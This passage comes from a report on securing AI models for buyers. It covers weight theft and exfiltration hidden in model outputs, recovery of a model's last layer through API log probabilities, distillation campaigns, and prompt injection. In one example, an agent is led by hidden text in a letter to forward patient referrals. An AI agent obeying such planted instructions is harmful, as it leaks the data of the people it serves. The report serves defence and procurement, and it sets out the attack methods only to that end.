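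Anthropic doesn't claim much more in its own documents. Its ASL-3 is a company standard, distinct from RAND's level 3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had designed this protection against most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods. Excluding those insiders could be enough to put the company below RAND's level 3, since RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders.

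According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report kept these exclusions and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. It also predicted that the problem would get harder, because developers are spreading their models over more data centres, some less secure than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through its official service.

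Buyers have little chance to check any of this. Anthropic publishes a list of ten controls on its weights, but in August it redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six. It has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but a customer can't tell which controls have gaps. Anthropic also holds general security certifications such as ISO 27001, which show that an auditor examined how the company manages security but don't assign a RAND level.

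RAND has studied how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security standards, and counts verification and enforcement among the essential parts of such a system. AI developers face no equivalent inspection of their weight security, so a buyer that asks for "level 3" will probably have to rely on the vendor's own assessment.

### Reducing access and protecting weights in use

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the cheapest defence, because every copy on a laptop, backup or test server needs the same protection as the main copy. Lisa Thiergart, the level 5 standard's lead author, said in the talk *Security* that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines, though they would probably move them into data centres.

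Developers should limit the number of people who have access to model weights. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. A thief with one stolen password therefore needs another person's help or a way around the system. This approach works less well for the servers that run the model for customers, because they read the weights all day and nobody can approve each use.

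Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to calculate an answer. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy them. Hardware-protected computing, usually sold as confidential computing, tries to close this gap:

1. The weights arrive at the computer in encrypted form.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is about to run. Engineers call this attestation.
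3. A separate server, controlled by the owner of the weights, checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if it approves of both.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the computer's administrators can't read.

This would suit a vendor that wants to install a secret model on a customer's machines. The buyer can also ask for the signed statement and check it against the software named in the contract.

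Current chips don't yet meet the level 5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for commercial products. An attacker might also combine permitted operations to extract data, and current systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

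### Slowing the copy down

Large models are harder to steal because they take time to transfer. Transferring a terabyte takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 100 days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. Anthropic introduced early limits of this kind in 2025 and said it hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed.

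Compression undermines this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, imagined an attacker who controls a model's server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers. The number of days needed is

> T = M / (c × E × N × s)

M is the size of the model and c is the factor by which compression shrinks it. E is the data each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of their data that can hide stolen weights. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

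Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%.

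The table applies their results to the trillion-parameter model. It assumes that the thief can use the entire 10 gigabytes a day and that the defender has a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day.

| Form of the model | Size | Days to copy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte (8 bits) per parameter | 1,000 GB | 100 | 37% |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 14 | 87% |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 12.5 GB | 1.25 | 99% |

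The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues inferred that a thief could restore a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 0.1 bits because its weights stayed close to the originals. The second row also extends a result from a very small model to a very large one. Their evidence suggests that larger models compress better, so a cautious operator should base its daily limit on the compressed size. For the theft to still take 100 days, the limit would have to fall to 1.44 gigabytes a day for the second row and 125 megabytes a day for the third.

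A busy service can't operate under such limits. Brown and colleagues assume that an ordinary text user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten gigabytes a day would serve about 330,000 such users, and 125 megabytes would serve about 4,200. A service with 100 million users would send out three terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the uncompressed model. The level 5 standard therefore treats outbound limits as a hard barrier only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls if it isn't.

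One such control is to check the model's answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the fact that hiding data in an answer must change it from what the model would normally write. A trusted computer can calculate how likely each part of the answer was, allowing for small differences between honest runs. Too many unlikely choices suggest that someone is using the answers to carry data. The check can't detect weights stolen on a physical drive.

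Brown and colleagues also tested defences built into the weights, and favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It is cheap and fairly hard to remove. It doesn't prevent theft, but it could help a vendor prove where a rival's model came from. If each copy carries a different mark, it could also help a buyer and vendor establish whose copy leaked.

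### Whose loss it is

The vendor of a hosted model has a strong commercial reason to guard the weights because it bears most of the loss if they are stolen. The buyer's query logs may be stored in the same data centre with weaker protection. The buyer also has some interest in the security of the weights, since a thief could use them to prepare attacks on its application. But a small customer that negotiates over weight security is probably using its bargaining power to protect the vendor's property.

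When a vendor installs a secret model on the buyer's machines, the buyer can cause a leak, so the vendor will want security terms of its own. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, such as audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. A buyer should find out before signing whether its staff can meet terms like these, because it may be liable if they can't.

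Outbound limits designed for a leading developer do almost nothing to protect the hospital. Suppose its contractor fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is 8 gigabytes, which a thief could transfer over the one-gigabit connection in 64 seconds. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would let the whole model out on the first day. If the contractor trained only a small set of added weights, the private part might be just 100 megabytes, and the thief could download the rest legally.

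The hospital needs strict access rules, encryption and a list of every copy of the weights. Protecting the weights much better than the patient letters used to train the model makes little sense while both are on the same network, since a thief would rather have the letters. The weights may be easier to lose, though, because engineers routinely copy models to test machines and backups and may not think of a file of numbers as patient data.

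### What the highest levels cost

Level 3 mostly requires good practice that a large company can afford. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Levels 4 and 5 change how people work. The draft level 5 standard cuts the network off from the internet, bans wireless devices from secure areas, and keeps each group of machines that handles weights in one building. Companies would have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

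For most buyers, the benefit wouldn't justify the price. A thief will take the least protected copy, so a customer gains little from guarding its own copy at level 5 if the vendor keeps the same model at level 3 elsewhere. Even governments have this problem. Anthropic's February report describes Claude models for national security customers that run on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds. The most capable of them was a further-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the company also sold commercially. The classified cloud protects the government's queries and the extra training, but a spy could try to steal the underlying model from the commercial systems. The strictest tier under section 1513 will have the same weakness if it covers only the copy the Pentagon uses.

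Society has a stronger reason than any single buyer to want higher security levels, because if a thief used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power stations, most of the victims would have no contract with the vendor. Faisal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who said both companies were "well below what you need" against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, another former official, said developers could do much more and that governments should require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some of the strongest safeguards the company once envisaged would be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone.

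A buyer that demands level 5 today will therefore get either no honest bids or a promise the vendor can't keep. A buyer that does need protection against states could ask for level 3 now, with evidence for each control and a priced option to move up later. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, but only after years of preparation, so the option is worth little unless the vendor has already begun preparing.

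## Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction requires only the ability to send queries and read the answers, and it takes two forms. An attacker can try to work out the model's parameters, so that the copy gives the same output for every input. Or they can train a new model on the answers, so that it does about as well at the tasks they care about. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, call the first aim fidelity and the second accuracy. Only the second approach has so far produced useful copies of large language models.

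### Solving for the parameters

The first approach goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked prediction services run by BigML and Amazon. These services returned a confidence score with each answer. In a logistic model, which adds up weighted features of the input and turns the total into a probability p, each score gives the attacker an equation:

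> log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the features x and reads p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. A model with 50 features has 51 unknowns, which can be found with 51 well-chosen queries. When the service returned only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", an attacker could still train an imitation on the labels, but this worked less well.

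Nobody can solve a large language model this way, because its many layers don't reduce to simple equations. Carlini and colleagues found a way to recover its last layer. The earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

> z = W·g

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One Llama model has 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

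A toy model with four possible outputs and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this matters. The attacker sees only the last three columns of the table.

| Output | Row of W | Scores for prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

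The third column of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would add another mixture of the first two columns, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the score table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. It stays at 2, the hidden width, however many prompts the attacker sends.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the score table Q into three matrices:

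> Q = U·Σ·Vᵀ

Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the table. For the toy model, they are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. Rounding errors would make the last value tiny instead of zero, so the attacker would look for the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047 on an open model with a hidden width of 2,048.

The same calculation recovers the last layer up to an unknown h-by-h matrix G, because U·Σ equals W·G. In the toy model, the first two score columns form a matrix of the form W·G, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). The attacker can't tell this matrix apart from the true W, since earlier layers that produced G⁻¹g instead of g would give the same scores.

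No commercial service known to the researchers showed customers every score. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. The attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token R. If y is the log probability the API returns, the score of token i relative to R is

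> z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave a full column of scores.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

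OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggested forbidding customers from using the bias and the log probabilities in the same query, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. Hiding the log probabilities doesn't fully stop the attack, but the best version without them needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

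Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. For a buyer of a large language model, this attack mostly shows how a minor API feature can leak information. It matters more to an agency that runs a simple risk-scoring model and shows outsiders exact probabilities. That agency could return rounded scores or labels instead, usually with little downside.

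### Training an imitation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher, and needs no equations. The attacker sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves its answers and fine-tunes the student to produce them. The two models can have completely different designs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful for training because they show the student how to reach a result. An attacker can also have the teacher grade answers and use the grades to guide the student's reinforcement learning. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes prompts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that had Anthropic's Claude model grade answers against a rubric.

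### The campaigns made public in 2026

In that account, published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced them through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as Defense One (2026) reported.

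In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
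|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |

Anthropic also accused a seventh developer, SenseTime, of buying conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them. Anthropic said MiniMax had set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the conversations.

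These numbers are one company's allegations about its competitors. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the US think tank SCSP, labels the counts it cites from February and June as unverified. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents gives the allegations some support. It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

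In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation. They added StepFun to the companies Anthropic had named, left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that period. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's lists of which model trained which.

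In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. After the September advisory, the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, Associated Press (2026) reported. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then, but they quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

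The White House had responded on 23 April with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. In it, the administration promised to share more information with American developers, help them detect extraction and look for ways to hold those responsible to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill matters to a buyer whose integrator installs a Chinese open-weight model, because the model's developer could end up on the list. By mid-October the government had not put any of the developers on its main trade blacklist over distillation, according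 to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

### How much ability a copy gains

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gave no scores, so outsiders can't judge the size of the gains. The research also found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject, and that the teacher model's safeguards did not carry over. Kratsios was more modest, writing that the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals but that their makers can sell them more cheaply, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

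Benchmarks can't settle the question. SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. It was narrowest soon after the earliest campaign the agencies have identified and long before most of the exchanges Anthropic counted. SCSP accepts that some of China's progress comes from its own engineering and that the index can't separate this from the effects of distillation.

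A better test would be to cut off the supply of model outputs and see what happens. Something like this began in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their blocks and Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 slipped, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). But Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres at about the same time, so the delays could come mostly from a lack of chips. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

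### Defences, and what they cost honest customers

**Withholding information.** Hiding scores helps against parameter extraction but does little against distillation, which needs only text. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek bypassed this by saving an encrypted reference to the reasoning and having Claude expand it in a new session. Anthropic responded by stopping new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning. Summaries also deprive honest buyers of evidence they could have used to investigate a bad answer.

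**Rate limits.** A cap on requests per account fails when an attacker has thousands of accounts. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. Xiaomi's average was about 13. Alibaba's was about 860 on its campaign's busiest day. A limit of 100 a day would not have affected the first two, and Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to send as many requests that day. Anthropic had already seen one reseller run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The same limit would prevent a hospital from using the service to sort several hundred letters a day.

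**Identity checks.** Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove who they are. This makes fake accounts harder to set up, but resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. If a buyer's key is stolen, a distillation campaign could run in its name and its own service could be suspended. Identity checks also cannot stop a developer from buying old conversations from somebody else. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to prevent than direct querying.

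**Detecting coordinated accounts.** Vendors look for accounts that share payment methods, send requests at the same times or repeat nearly the same prompt. But eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that heavy business use produces some of the same signals. If the hospital used a hosted model, for example, the acceptance test described earlier would involve sending 2,000 almost identical requests about one narrow task from a new account.

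This matters because the three agencies advise vendors to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected hospital would get worse answers without knowing it. It might reject a good model or, if the alteration came later, misplace an urgent letter. Blocking the account would be less harmful because the hospital would notice. A buyer has good reason to register the accounts it uses for testing and to ask the vendor to promise never to secretly degrade the answers it receives.

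**Marks that identify copies.** The watermark in the weights described earlier helps to identify a stolen file, but a student has weights of its own. A vendor can mark the text instead. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into two groups before each token, and the model slightly favours one of them. If the groups are equal in size and g of n tokens come from the favoured one, the evidence for the mark is

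> z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

With 5,200 favoured tokens out of 10,000, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 texts. Tom Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that a student trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of the mark. An attacker can weaken the trace by rewriting the answers before training on them. A trace also doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the student's developer may have collected marked text from public web pages.

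No defence works well alone. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can win this contest. The practical aim is to make copying slower and more expensive.

### What the logs reveal about the buyer

A vendor has to observe how customers use its model to recognise distillation. Metadata such as payments, network addresses and request times is enough to find many fake accounts, but the vendor usually has to examine prompts as well to recognise an attempt to extract reasoning. Carlini and colleagues noted that limiting queries per prompt across many accounts would similarly require pooling users' queries, which would create serious privacy risks. Anthropic says that people evading its controls abuse arrangements under which the company keeps no customer data.

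According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, which let Anthropic's investigators read and describe them. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These users didn't know Anthropic was receiving their requests. Anyone who buys a hosted model could have their data exposed in the same way if the vendor forwards queries, and the buyer's acceptance tests would then have measured another company's model.

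A public buyer's logs can be just as revealing. A competition authority's questions may identify a company it plans to investigate. Even without the text of the queries, a sudden rise in night-time use by a military office might suggest an operation. If vendors, cloud companies and resellers share intelligence, as the advisory calls for, more organisations could receive data about the buyer's accounts. The October 2026 federal clause defines government usage information, and that definition affects how much of this data a vendor may keep.

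Full logging reduces the buyer's confidentiality mainly to protect the vendor's property, so the buyer should not accept it automatically. A ministry with a verified identity and a fixed network address is very different from a reseller with thousands of disposable accounts. The vendor could restrict the ministry's key to that address, run its detector as queries arrive and keep only the alarms, while the ministry keeps the full logs. If the detector raised an alarm, the two could examine the relevant queries together. The vendor would lose the ability to search old queries for newly discovered techniques. That loss seems acceptable for a known customer, although a vendor might reasonably want more logging for an integrator that serves many clients through one account.

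### Theft or breach of terms

American officials and the House bill call unauthorised distillation theft. Anthropic's February account made the narrower charge that the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a neutral technique and rejects "theft of U.S. intellectual property" as grounds for sanctions.

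The argument for calling it theft is that the copier gains much of the value of expensive research without paying for it. The argument against is that the vendor still has its model, the copier never touches the weights, and the vendor sold the answers one by one. SCSP treats authorisation as the key distinction, which seems right but still groups several different acts under one name. Using stolen cards and API keys is wrong whatever happens to the answers. A customer who pays for its own access and trains a rival model on the answers has broken a contract. A developer who buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the vendor's terms, so the vendor would find it harder to claim breach of contract.

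The word "theft" also affects defence contracts. Section 1512 names model extraction, but section 1513 refers to theft, so a contractor could argue that section 1513 doesn't require it to prevent distillation. A contract meant to cover distillation should name "training another model on the system's outputs without permission" rather than rely on "theft".

A buyer or its contractor can also breach such a clause. Suppose the hospital's contractor uses a hosted model to write several thousand artificial referral letters and adds them to the fine-tuning data. This is distillation, and the hosted model's terms may forbid it, depending on whether they ban all training on outputs or only the training of competing models. The hospital should get the vendor's written permission before the contractor starts, because removing the letters afterwards would require retraining the fine-tuned model.

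## Attacks through the inputs of a running system

An attacker can also supply inputs that make a running system misbehave. Unlike a backdoor trigger, these inputs work on a model nobody has tampered with. Prompt injection, for example, needs only text that the model will read.

### One letter's route through an agent

Suppose the hospital turns its letter-sorting system into an agent that reads the referral mailbox, looks up patients' records and emails clinics to arrange appointments. An attacker sends a referral letter containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's referrals to an address the attacker controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes much the same attack on an ordinary inbox.

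1. The letter reaches the mailbox. The mail filter checks for malicious code and finds none, because the attack is only a sentence.
2. A secretary asks the agent to summarise the morning's letters. The application extracts the text of each one and discards the colours, so the hidden line now looks like any other.
3. The application joins the developer's instructions, the secretary's request and the letters into one sequence of tokens and passes it to the model.
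4. The model generates a continuation of that sequence. If the attacker's line has enough influence, the continuation includes a request to search the mailbox and another to send an email.
5. The application carries out both requests using the agent's own login. In the mail server's records, an authorised account has sent an ordinary message.

The secretary may still get an accurate summary and have no reason to suspect anything. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the hospital and can send the same letter to a thousand other inboxes. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) notes that injected text can also arrive in a web page, a support ticket or the output of a software tool.

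### Why the model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Databases have a similar weakness. If a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can add commands of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent. Developers mark where the system's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved document begin, and train the model to give the first two priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model learns the priority from examples. It usually follows that priority, but the software does not enforce it.

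Training the model to ignore every instruction in a document would make the agent much less useful. A genuine referral may include a request to copy the hospital's reply to the patient's physiotherapist, and the secretary would probably want the agent to do that. The attacker can phrase a request just as politely. The two requests differ in whether the hospital would approve of the action, which the model can only guess.

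### The Copilot flaw

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a customer's emails and documents, leak that customer's data. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the flaw, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. An attack using an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, put the stolen data in a link and, according to *Trust No AI* (2024), sent it only if the user clicked the link.

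The 2025 attack, demonstrated by researchers, removed that step. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

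The same paper describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. This flaw leaked data from the service's own servers, so a buyer that monitors only its own browsers, computers and network could miss such a leak.

Attackers are also trying prompt injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that flaws in Salesforce's agents had exposed customer records. The data could leave through DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address, which few people would expect to carry messages.

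### How often the attacks work

Anthropic and OpenAI published results from nearly the same test in September 2026. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, took about 1,800 successful attacks from public competitions and ran them on newer models. With 15 attempts per scenario, the chance of at least one success was 1.0% against Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic. The most resistant model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two vendors' results is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its figure excludes its safeguards against prompt injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

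The attacks in that test were fixed in advance. Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the test scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For the fixed set, this share is Gray Swan's estimate.

| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
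| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 15 | No | Not given | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 15 | No | 1.0% | Not given |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | 10 | No, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 9% (10 of 110) | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer's screen | 200 | Yes, to the scenarios | 14% (2 of 14) | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 | Yes, to the scenarios | 95% (38 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) |

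The coding row counts scenarios and uses the stronger of two versions of the attacker. That version succeeded in 56.87% of individual attempts without the safeguards and 12.80% with them. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers don't usually know the exact task and may get caught if they try repeatedly. That point is fair for a private system but weaker for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy an account and practise on it.

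Vendors sometimes report only the success rate per attempt, which can look reassuringly small. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, so p is 0.21%. The formula gives a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. But real attempts aren't independent. The weaker version of the coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. At that rate, the formula predicts that all 40 scenarios would be broken within 200 attempts, but 9 were not. Some tasks are much safer than others, so a buyer learns more from results for each scenario than from an average.

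The safest type of task can change from one model to the next. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer's screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Fable 5.1, by contrast, was most vulnerable when coding. The attackers may not have been the same in both tests, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the safest use last year is still the safest.

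When Fable 5.1's separate filters for dangerous cyber or biology content flag a request, an older model answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test, and every successful attack came through the older model, none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, since the filters could have diverted the most dangerous requests. Diversion is much rarer in ordinary use, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put it at under 5% of sessions for the previous version. Still, a buyer who tests a hosted model needs to know which model produced each answer.

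Vendors write their own system cards, and the summaries can make the results look better than the tables do. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had disclosed weaker protection against prompt injection "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared only ten weeks after the card for version 5.1.

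### When the attacker adapts

A low success rate for fixed attacks may mean only that the attacks are old. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers who could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. Human testers also beat both of these defences, hundreds of times in all.

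*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight defences against prompt injection, in which adaptive attackers beat every one more than half the time. It argues that this happens because strengthening a single detector leaves the attacker with the same problem, only slightly harder. Defences last longer if they depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

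PromptArmor, which assesses the risks of AI vendors, gives another reason to distrust a perfect score. It says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a buyer who had relied on the other benchmarks would have concluded that the model had none.

Vendors benefit from attacking their own models. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses it to train its production models. On the company's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Such training makes successful attacks rarer and more difficult, but it doesn't stop every attack, so the buyer has to plan for an occasional success.

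### Controls outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 took at most 10 rounds to reveal all the secrets the researchers had embedded, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that worked used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

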